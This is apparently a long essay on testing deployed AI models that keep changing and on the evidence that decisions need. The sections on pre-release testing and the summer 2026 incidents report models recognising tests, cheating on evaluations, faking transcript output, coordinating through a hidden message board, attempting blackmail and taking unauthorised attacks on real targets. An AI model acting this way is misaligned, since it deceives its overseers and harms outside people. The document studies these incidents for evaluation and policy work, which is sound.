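Living reviews are easier to correct than ordinary ones, because a team that searches for new studies every month can also check whether any study it included has been withdrawn. It can publish the average with and without any study whose data no outsider has seen. *The lesson of ivermectin* (Lawrence et al., 2021) goes further and argues that reviewers should ask for individual patients' records and exclude trials whose authors refuse. For AI studies, the equivalent would be the models' replies and the participants'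 anonymised answers. Honest teams sometimes cannot share these because of privacy, so a strict rule would exclude some genuine studies as well as fraudulent ones.

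## Testing deployed models that keep changing

Hospital staff who read a living review of chatbot trials will often find that the newest trial tested last year's model, while their patients are using this month's. Somebody then has to judge whether the old result still holds, which depends on what the developer has changed since.

### What "the model" includes

Researchers usually identify a model by its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. But products like ChatGPT and Claude include more than the weights, and the developer can change any part of them without announcing it.

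| Part of the product | What it does | A change that could affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the conversation so far into a reply | Further training makes the model more flattering |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A new line tells it to be blunt |
| Tools and memory | Let it search the web, run programs or recall earlier chats | The developer turns on memory for everyone |
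| Safeguards | Block dangerous requests and replies, often with separate programs | A filter becomes stricter after an attack |
| Settings | Control how random the replies are and how long the model can reason | The default reasoning time becomes shorter |
| Servers | Run all of the above | Some requests go to machines with the wrong settings |

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI said the cause was an update to the code around the language model, not the model itself. The update was active for 16 hours.

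After users complained that Claude had got worse, Anthropic traced the problem to faults in how it was running the model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A team that studied the model during that hour would have tested a partly faulty product while reporting the correct version name.

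Developers sell programmers access to date-stamped versions of their models, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, whose weights stay fixed. Researchers can repeat a test on the same version until the developer withdraws that version. But they are testing it without ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, and perhaps without some of its filters, so it is not quite the same system that patients use.

### How GPT-4 changed in three months

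*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of model drift, a change in behaviour under the same product name. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the preprint, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become much less capable.

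The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June score of 51% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, and the 2.4% on the original test suggests that this answer was "not prime". GPT-4 had got worse at the task, but much of the original drop came from a change in its default answer.

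The programming results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that an automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, about 70% of the June programs passed. The model had probably become better at programming, but software that passed its code straight to another program would have broken.

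Over the same three months, GPT-4 became harder to misuse. When given a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, it answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Whether GPT-4 had got better or worse therefore depended on what was measured.

### Deciding whether an old result still applies

Evidence that a model can do something usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A later model in the same line can usually do the same task, though a developer may replace an expensive default model with a cheaper and weaker one.

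A finding that a model *cannot* do something goes out of date much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by late 2025. Kovacs reported on 2 December 2026, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. Such a finding may even be wrong on the day of the test, since AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their apparent capability.

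Learned tendencies such as flattery or deception can become weaker or stronger, because developers deliberately train against some and can accidentally strengthen others. For example, Claude Opus 4's system card reports that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in other tests of the same model. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer attempt blackmail. But Anthropic also described agents in follow-up tests altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. The concern that a model may act against its user's instructions therefore remains, even though the 84% figure is out of date.

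An improvement on one test can also be a poor guide to results on another. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic system card, gives a total failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview on one test of reckless behaviour. But Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time when testers wrote the opening of its reply. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

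Results about safeguards go out of date fastest, since a developer can change a filter in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. When researchers report a successful jailbreak, the developer will often block that prompt, so a later test should use new prompts of the same type as well as the original. Retesting only the original would not show whether similar prompts still work.

Findings about how people use AI probably stay valid the longest. The participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how fast they were working. Neither habit disappears when a company releases a new model. But people learn with practice, and a chatbot that asks better questions may prompt them to mention the missing symptoms, so these findings still need an occasional check.

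The size of the change also matters. A new system prompt can alter a model's tone or make it refuse more often, but it can't give the model much knowledge it lacked. New weights could change almost anything. The developer's description is not a reliable guide, since OpenAI expected the flattering GPT-4o update to be subtle. Evaluators do better to send a few hundred ordinary prompts to the old and new versions and count how often the replies differ enough that a user would act differently.

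### A repeat test with 300 questions

Suppose that last year doctors sent a chatbot 300 descriptions of emergencies, and it failed to recommend emergency care for 36 of them (12%). The developer has since replaced the model. The doctors kept the descriptions and the replies, so they send the same descriptions to the new version. They then score the old and new replies together, without knowing which version wrote each reply, in case their standards have shifted.

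Before they start, they decide that a change of five percentage points in either direction would matter to a hospital. Only the descriptions on which the two versions differ can tell them about a change. If b is the number that only the old version got wrong, c the number that only the new version got wrong, and n the total, then

change = (c − b) ÷ n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

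Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old failures but introduces 9 new ones. The failure rate changes by (9 − 12) ÷ 300, or −1 percentage point, with a standard error of √(21 − 0.03) ÷ 300, or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −4.0 to +2.0 points. The whole interval lies within five points of zero, so the hospital can keep using the old result. The table shows two other possible outcomes.

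| Failures, new version | Only old version wrong | Only new version wrong | Change in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 12 | 9 | −1 (−4.0 to +2.0) | Old result still holds |
| 24 | 18 | 6 | −4 (−7.2 to −0.8) | Unclear, so test more descriptions |
| 6 | 31 | 1 | −10 (−13.5 to −6.5) | Old result is out of date |

Keeping the old replies makes the interval much narrower. If the doctors had only the published figure of 36 failures in 300, they would have to treat the two tests as separate samples, and the interval in the first row would run from −6.1 to +4.1, too wide to settle the question.

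Some differences will be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the old version is still available, the doctors can run it twice to see how often its answers change. They should also read the nine new failures. If all nine concern children, the new version is worse for a children's hospital even though the overall rate has barely changed.

A scripted test like this can't check a finding about how people perform when using a model, but a small trial sometimes can. In the Oxford trial, fewer than 35% of people using a chatbot identified the condition, while the models alone identified it about 95% of the time. If 40 out of 100 people identified the condition with a new model, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 50%. That would show that most of the gap remained, but the trial would be too small to detect a modest improvement.

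### Studies built to be rerun

Repeating a test is much cheaper if the team planned for it. The team fixes the questions and scoring rules in a protocol, and writes a script that sends the questions and records the date, settings and exact version. It also keeps some questions private. When a new version appears, someone runs the script and adds a point to a graph. (A platform trial applies the same idea to experiments with people.)

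Readers can also use a graph to estimate how quickly an old figure goes out of date. AISI's trends report describes performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 18 months to appear understates current performance by a factor of about 4.8 (2^(18/8)). This correction is uncertain, because AISI later found that the doubling rate for its set of autonomous cyber tasks had sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. A projection from the old graph would therefore have been too low.

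Once every new model passes a frozen test, the test is no longer useful for comparing them, and the team needs a harder one. Before retiring the old test, the team should run both on the same few models. Otherwise it won't know whether a lower score on the new test reflects a weaker model or harder questions. If the team raises the limit on computing power to suit newer models, it should also report results under the old limit, so that readers can separate progress in the models from the effect of the extra computing power.

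Researchers can keep a copy of a model with open weights, which anyone can download, and rerun it years later to check whether the test itself has changed. Findings about closed models can also apply to later open ones. In 2026 AISI found that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A dangerous ability found in a closed model may therefore appear in an open model within months, and anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards.

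### Advance change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires new authorisation for a change to a medical device's software that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That makes frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, US law has expressly let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

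Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a manufacturer's plan for updating a device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it each quarter on scans from new hospitals. The protocol could require the retrained program to find at least 95% of bleeds in a set of scans not used to develop it, without raising more false alarms than before. If it failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. A change that gave the program a new medical purpose would generally fall outside the plan.

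Under such a plan, the manufacturer decides before each update what evidence that update needs. This could suit chatbots well, but it would be harder to apply to them than to a program for reading brain scans, which has only one purpose. People use ChatGPT for everything from homework to questions about chest pain, and no list of tests could cover every use. A company that builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's model also cannot promise to control the changes OpenAI makes.

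A hospital could still apply much of the idea through its contract by asking for a dated version, a month's notice of any change, time to run its own 300 questions, and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails. The test set is the weak point for both hospitals and the FDA. A manufacturer that reuses the same scans every quarter will gradually tune its program to them, and good scores will then be weaker evidence of how the program performs on new patients.

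### Why testing before release is not enough

One cause of the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe is statistical. If a model answers 60% of a sample of questions correctly, researchers can predict its score on further questions from the same set. But according to the 2024 paper on what evaluations can do, it is unclear how far the ability will carry over to a different setting. Real users bring longer conversations, more unusual problems and tools that the test designers didn't think to include.

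Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. More models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. AISI has seen both problems. It put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI and one of its staff. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

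If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing can greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in real use, the rate there will be about 9.6%, more than three times as high. More test runs would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

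A model that mistakes a real situation for a harmless exercise may also attack a target it would otherwise have left alone. Investigators therefore need to know how a model interpreted its situation as well as whether it misbehaved in a test. Its written reasoning is only partial evidence of that interpretation.

### Usage data, staged release and outside access

Records of real use avoid the problem of invented tasks and cover far more cases than a test can. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions. That rate is low, but 0.01% of 100 million completions would be 10,000. Monitoring can find only what it was designed to detect, and conversations rarely show what the user did next. Privacy rules also limit what staff can read, which Anthropic gave as one reason it was slow to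 diagnose Claude's faults in 2025.

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, checks for problems and then widens access. A small stage can miss rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a stage with 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no cases, while one with 300,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Someone still has to notice the harm, and harms that take months to develop will not appear in a stage that lasts a week. If the developer chooses the early users at random, the stage also works as an A/B test. If it invites enthusiasts or security experts, the results mostly describe those groups rather than users in general.

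Outside testers can run checks that the developer did not think of or would rather not run, but they need access to the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. This became a practical problem when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September 2026. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until US authorities had finished testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

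Under a US arrangement, companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model's cyber abilities before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted in August that officials did not plan to publish the details. Secret tests can still lead to a safer release, but other researchers can't repeat them or find out which version officials tested.

### The incidents of summer 2026

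In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in which they had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The investigation that followed is probably the best recent case of outside access producing evidence quickly. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, as Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the events it covers.

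OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and did not pay them. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using a hidden message board to help each other cheat. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. An outsider with only the public facts would probably have guessed that they were looking for the answers.

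Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned remedies. Nearly all their data came from one week, although agents had been using such message boards since May. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The findings therefore show what OpenAI's agents could do under pressure, but provide little evidence of how often a released model would do the same for a customer.

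They also cast doubt on transcripts, a basic source of evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, so the record didn't match what the computer had done. Greenblatt's team found the fakes it saw easy to spot, and didn't see agents alter the original logs for that week. But researchers who grade a model from its transcripts now need to check them against records that the model cannot access.

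METR had been asking for such inquiries. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

AISI had its own incident that month, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

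Most of the 17 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left behind, so the actions are not 17 separate observations about Mythos 5. Confidence interval formulas assume that runs are independent, which was not true here or among OpenAI's agents. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate way to succeed.

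AISI stopped all related tests on 28 July, within about an hour of the alert, and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most evaluations. For about nine weeks, a leading public tester did not run some of its most informative tests. Other work continued, including the simulations with GPT-6 Astra, but the pause overlapped with the White House's request and the releases of 22 September.

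Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. All the cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four cases from unrelated tests would be.

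Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* covers the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. Models used various configuration errors, but without compromising systems outside the sandbox.

### The cost in realism

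AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and because an agent that can't download a common tool may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. The filters were off because AISI wanted to know the most the models could do. Tests without internet access are safer, but they may underestimate what a model can do for a determined criminal.

Evaluators have options between open internet access and none. They can allow a short list of websites, or provide copies of the software libraries an agent is likely to need. They can also build imitation websites with simulated people, but these give the agent more clues that it is being tested. A simulated software maintainer also can't show whether a real one would accept malicious code.

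Live monitoring has a drawback too. Anthropic has built a program that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects people outside the test, but ending the task prevents researchers from learning whether the model would have done something worse or stopped by itself.

The new precautions also make it harder to compare scores over time. If AISI tested GPT-5.5 with open internet access and tests its successor without it, the difference between their scores will reflect both the change in the model and the change in the test. AISI could separate the two by testing GPT-5.5 again under the new precautions, if OpenAI still offers it.

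Evaluators could also directly estimate how much restricting internet access lowers a model's scores, using harmless tasks such as repairing a broken program on an isolated machine. If a model completes 40% of these tasks with ordinary internet access and 30% with access only to approved sites, a score of 30% on dangerous tasks under the same restriction might correspond to about 40% without it. This assumes that the restriction hinders both kinds of task equally, which is doubtful when the dangerous ones depend on deceiving strangers online.

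## How much evidence a decision needs

Hospitals, developers and governments have to act before they are certain, however well evaluators test a model. The five methods can help them with different decisions at different times.

| Method | Time to first result | Main source of error | Cost | Independence | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner reports | Hours to days | Selection effect, and no denominator | Almost nothing to post, more to verify | Usually free of the developer, but often not of each other | Investigate, warn, undo a recent update |
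| Preprints | Usually 6 to 30 hours after submission midweek, once the study is finished | Mistakes that no reviewer has looked for, and tests left out | Free to post, on top of the cost of the study | Depends on who ran the study | Warn, tighten a safeguard, repeat the study |
| Rapid-cycle trials | Days for a company's A/B test, 89 days for RECOVERY's first major finding | People and tasks missing from the trial | Often thousands of participants | A/B tests need the developer, other trials often do not | Restrict, redesign or withdraw a product |
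| Registered reports | About 17 weeks from submitting the plan, if the team posts a preprint | A poor measure that reviewers also miss | The study, plus about 11 weeks of review before it starts | The journal promises to publish whatever the result | Settle a disputed question |
| Living systematic reviews | Months after the first studies (the EPPI Centre's map takes a median of 91 days from search to publication) | Averages across different models, and flaws the studies share | About one person-year for an ordinary Cochrane review, plus updates | Reviewers can be independent even if the studies are not | Set lasting guidance or purchasing rules |

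The last column is only a rough guide, because the evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI did not need a trial to justify undoing the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, because undoing it unnecessarily would have done very little harm.

### A rule for when to act

Suppose doctors suspect that the current version of a chatbot discourages people from going to hospital in an emergency. Let p be the probability that they are right, L the loss if they are right and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. If acting would avert the whole loss, it costs C whether or not the doctors are right, while doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. It therefore makes sense to act when

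p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold: act when p is greater than C ÷ L.

A warning next to the chatbot's health answers might do a tenth as much harm as the loss it is meant to prevent, mainly because some people would ignore good advice. Withdrawing the answers might do half as much harm as that loss, because people would lose the good answers along with the bad. The warning is then justified only if the probability of the loss is above 10%, and withdrawal only if it is above 50%.

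Each new piece of evidence changes p according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 for practitioner reports could mean that such a cluster of posts appears for 60% of real problems and 20% of imaginary ones. The calculation uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the doctors' suspicion starts with a probability of 5%, its odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 0.158, which converts back to a probability of 0.158 ÷ 1.158, or about 14%.

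| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability | Warn? | Withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.053 | 5% | No | No |
| Practitioner reports | 3 | 0.158 | 14% | Yes | No |
| Preprint | 4 | 0.632 | 39% | Yes | No |
| Randomised trial | 10 | 6.32 | 86% | Yes | Yes |

So the practitioner reports are enough for a warning, while the withdrawal has to wait for the trial.

All these inputs are invented. The ratio for practitioner reports is probably the hardest to estimate, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users attracts complaints about almost everything. If a similar cluster of posts appeared for 90% of real problems and 75% of imaginary ones, the ratio would be 1.2, and the probability would rise only from 5% to 6%.

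The warning may also prevent only part of the loss. If half the people who see it ignore it, the threshold doubles to 20%, and the reports alone no longer justify the warning.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the starting probability. An official who starts at 1% instead of 5% would reach 3% after the reports, 11% after the preprint and 55% after the trial. One who starts at 20% would reach 43%, 75% and 97%. The second official would warn people immediately and withdraw the health answers after the preprint, while the first would still be deciding whether a warning was worthwhile. After the trial, both would put the probability above 50%.

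The trial could also find no harm. A trial would have a likelihood ratio of 10 if, for example, it detected a real harm 80% of the time and reported harm 8% of the time when there was none. A negative result would then have a ratio of 20% ÷ 92%, or about 0.22, and would lower the probability of harm from 39% to 12%. The official should then drop the idea of withdrawal but keep the warning.

### Shared sources and older versions

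Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each source adds new information. Suppose the preprint describes the same patients their doctors had posted about. A cautious reader would then count only the stronger source, so the combined ratio would be 4 instead of 12.

The trial may also have tested an older version of the chatbot. Suppose that if the current version is harmful, there is a 70% chance that the old one was too. If the current version is safe, there is a 30% chance that the old one was harmful and the developer has since fixed it. The trial would then find harm 58% of the time if the current version is harmful (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 8%) and 30% of the time if it is safe (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 8%). A finding of harm would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the current version, instead of 10.

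| Situation | After reports | After preprint | After trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources, current version | 14% | 39% | 86% |
| Preprint and reports describe the same patients | 14% | 17% | 68% |
| Trial tested an older version | 14% | 39% | 55% |
| Both problems | 14% | 17% | 29% |

When both problems are present, the probability of harm is only 29% even when three sources all point to it. That supports a warning but not a withdrawal. A short repeat test on the current version could then be more useful than another large study of the old one.

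Waiting for better evidence leaves less harm to prevent. At the six-week half-life among Vercel's users, three quarters of the harm a model would have done has already happened after 12 weeks, so withdrawing it then averts only a quarter of the original loss. Part of the cost of withdrawal may also shrink as fewer people rely on the model. But if the cost is fixed at half the original loss, for example because a hospital has to rebuild its website, withdrawal is no longer worthwhile even if the harm is certain. This calculation doesn't apply to a harm that continues in later versions, because the loss continues too.

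### Waiting for observed harm

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, insisting that the state's approach be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues had opposed the bill in an open letter, which said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or helping to create weapons.

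*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes others who took a similar view. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of older computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who corrected the prime-number test of GPT-4, wrote in 2024 that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI were not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued more narrowly that "highly committal" policies should need strong evidence of risk.

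The decision rule supports the narrower claim. A law that blocks a useful model does serious harm if the danger is imaginary, and it may stay in force long after the model is out of use. Doctors who adopted ivermectin for COVID-19 because of early reviews also acted too soon, relying partly on a suspect trial.

But developers have to prepare for some severe harms before seeing them happen, as Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The company still leaves aside the most speculative risks and concentrates on those where it can foresee how a model might gain the necessary capabilities. For misuse, it tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and adds safeguards if it does. Regulators could use the same kind of evidence, since a model's ability to help with an attack can be measured before anyone attempts one.

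Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Newsom, who had requested their advice in the month of his veto. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. The evidence they accept includes comparisons with earlier technologies, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Like Casado, they recommend focusing on marginal risk, but they treat gaps in the evidence as a reason for policies that would fill them.

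Refusing to estimate the probability of an accident doesn't avoid the need to judge it. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and a safeguard that would prevent it costs $20 million. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of the accident is above 2%. An official who rejects the safeguard because nobody knows the probability is in effect treating the probability as below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is still serious, however. No trial can distinguish 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened, so the answer depends mostly on the starting estimate. Someone who assumes a large enough loss can also use the rule to justify almost any measure, including one that causes its own disaster. Officials can at least ask for a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and have researchers test whichever steps can be tested. The laboratory trial with novices tested one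 step toward a biological weapon by checking whether AI makes untrained people competent at lab work.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that setting a high standard of evidence can prevent anyone from meeting it, because companies can keep the relevant information to themselves. For example, Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers and researchers could not learn from the failure.

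Companies may also avoid writing problems down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help someone who sues the company. If the law requires every developer to document risks, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no record. Courts can also compare its precautions with those of its competitors, which gives it a reason to be at least as careful.

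Their solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 objectives, including:

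- registering advanced models with the government
- having outsiders assess their risks
- monitoring models after release
- protecting whistleblowers
- reporting incidents promptly

By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

The chatbot example gives an idea of what such rules could be worth. Set the loss from harm at 100, so that the loss from withdrawal is 50. After the preprint, the probability of harm is 39%, so an official who cannot get a trial will leave the chatbot available, with an expected loss of about 39. An official who can get one will withdraw the chatbot only if the result is positive. The 36% chance of a positive result adds 18 to the expected loss, and the 8% chance that the chatbot is harmful and the trial misses it adds 8. The total is about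 26, so the trial reduces the expected loss by about 13. A rule that gave researchers the access they needed for this trial would be worthwhile if it cost less than 13% of the loss from harm, assuming the result arrived before the harm did.

If the same trial were run before anyone had posted a report, it could not change the withdrawal decision, because even a positive result would raise the probability only from 5% to 34%, below the 50% threshold. That result could still justify a warning. Process rules are therefore most valuable when the evidence is close to a threshold and someone is prepared to act on the result.

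Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that the duties would burden developers. They reply that major developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. The second is that the information could lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to persuade them.

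The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker for small developers, which may not have made such commitments. Casper and colleagues would apply some duties only to models above a set cost or amount of computing power used in training, though they acknowledge that both are poor measures of risk. Bommasani and colleagues add that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen, so a fixed threshold may increasingly miss capable models.

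Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and some of the statements are strikingly alike. They found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. (The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.) These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a delay, but they do not show that the argument for strong evidence is wrong, since someone with no company ties could make the same argument.

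The two sides disagree less about process rules than the dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments require more disclosure, protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and collect reports of harm after release. They also note that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers over AI.

More evidence may not settle a dispute if experts disagree about what it means. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the AI field has many ways to generate evidence, a few ways to bring it together, and no established process for finding out what researchers agree on. It proposes that the NeurIPS conference start one, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel ties words such as "likely" to stated probabilities and records dissent. An official could use a stated probability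 directly in a decision rule, but not a phrase such as "growing concern".

The climate panel has published six main assessments in 37 years, so it would be a poor model for speed. NeurIPS gets much of its funding from AI companies, but Bommasani thinks its organisers could manage this conflict of interest. He wrote before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, which now does some of this work.

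### Minimum viable evidence

Designers and scientists often have to show that a technology causes harm before they can test a remedy. Orben and Matias propose a lower threshold, minimum viable evidence, that would let testing begin while research into the harm continues.

Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms, so a developer could randomly give half its users a version that asks about them. If these users made better decisions, the developer would have a remedy and some evidence that missing information was part of the problem. The developer wouldn't first need to establish exactly how much harm the old version had done.

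The decision rule supports this approach because a small test has much smaller downsides than a permanent change for everyone. Someone with chest pain might still waste ten minutes answering questions, so the test would need a rule for stopping early. A low threshold for testing a remedy does not justify a low threshold for imposing it on a whole industry.

According to the University of Cambridge, affected communities, members of the public or "science courts" could set the evidence thresholds. A science court would be a group of experts convened to assess the evidence quickly. It could have ruled on chatbots and delusions within weeks of the first reports. But a small group's fast ruling can depend on who is in the group, so the court should publish its evidence and any dissent, and set a date to revisit the question.

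Orben and Matias would also lower the evidence threshold when a company obstructs independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. Companies would then no longer benefit from keeping evidence scarce.

A developer's silence about its test results can also be evidence. If developers publish reassuring results 80% of the time and worrying results 40% of the time, a developer that has run the tests is three times as likely to publish nothing when the results are worrying (60%) as when they are reassuring (20%). That is the same likelihood ratio as for the practitioner reports in the example.

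When a company withholds safety evidence, an official has to be careful not to count its silence twice, by both raising the estimated probability of harm and lowering the threshold for acting. Lowering the threshold as well makes sense only as a deliberate penalty for obstruction. A company with a good reason for secrecy could avoid the penalty by showing the material to an independent examiner.

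Their other suggestion is a list of chatbots ranked by their potential for harm, like the lists of products that an independent body keeps in chemistry. Schools and hospitals could use it to choose safer chatbots before any government had decided to ban the worst. A company could lose customers because of a wrong ranking, but the list's publisher could correct the error much faster than a legislature could repeal a law. Each entry would need to name a model version and a test date.

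### Evidence and political will

Some AI safety campaigners think the main obstacle is a lack of political will. In their view, researchers have already identified plenty of sensible precautions, but governments have not adopted them because too few politicians understand the danger or treat it as urgent. They think another study would make little difference because these politicians do not read studies. They also doubt that a serious incident would be enough by itself, because politicians who have never heard why AI might be dangerous may not recognise the incident as a warning.

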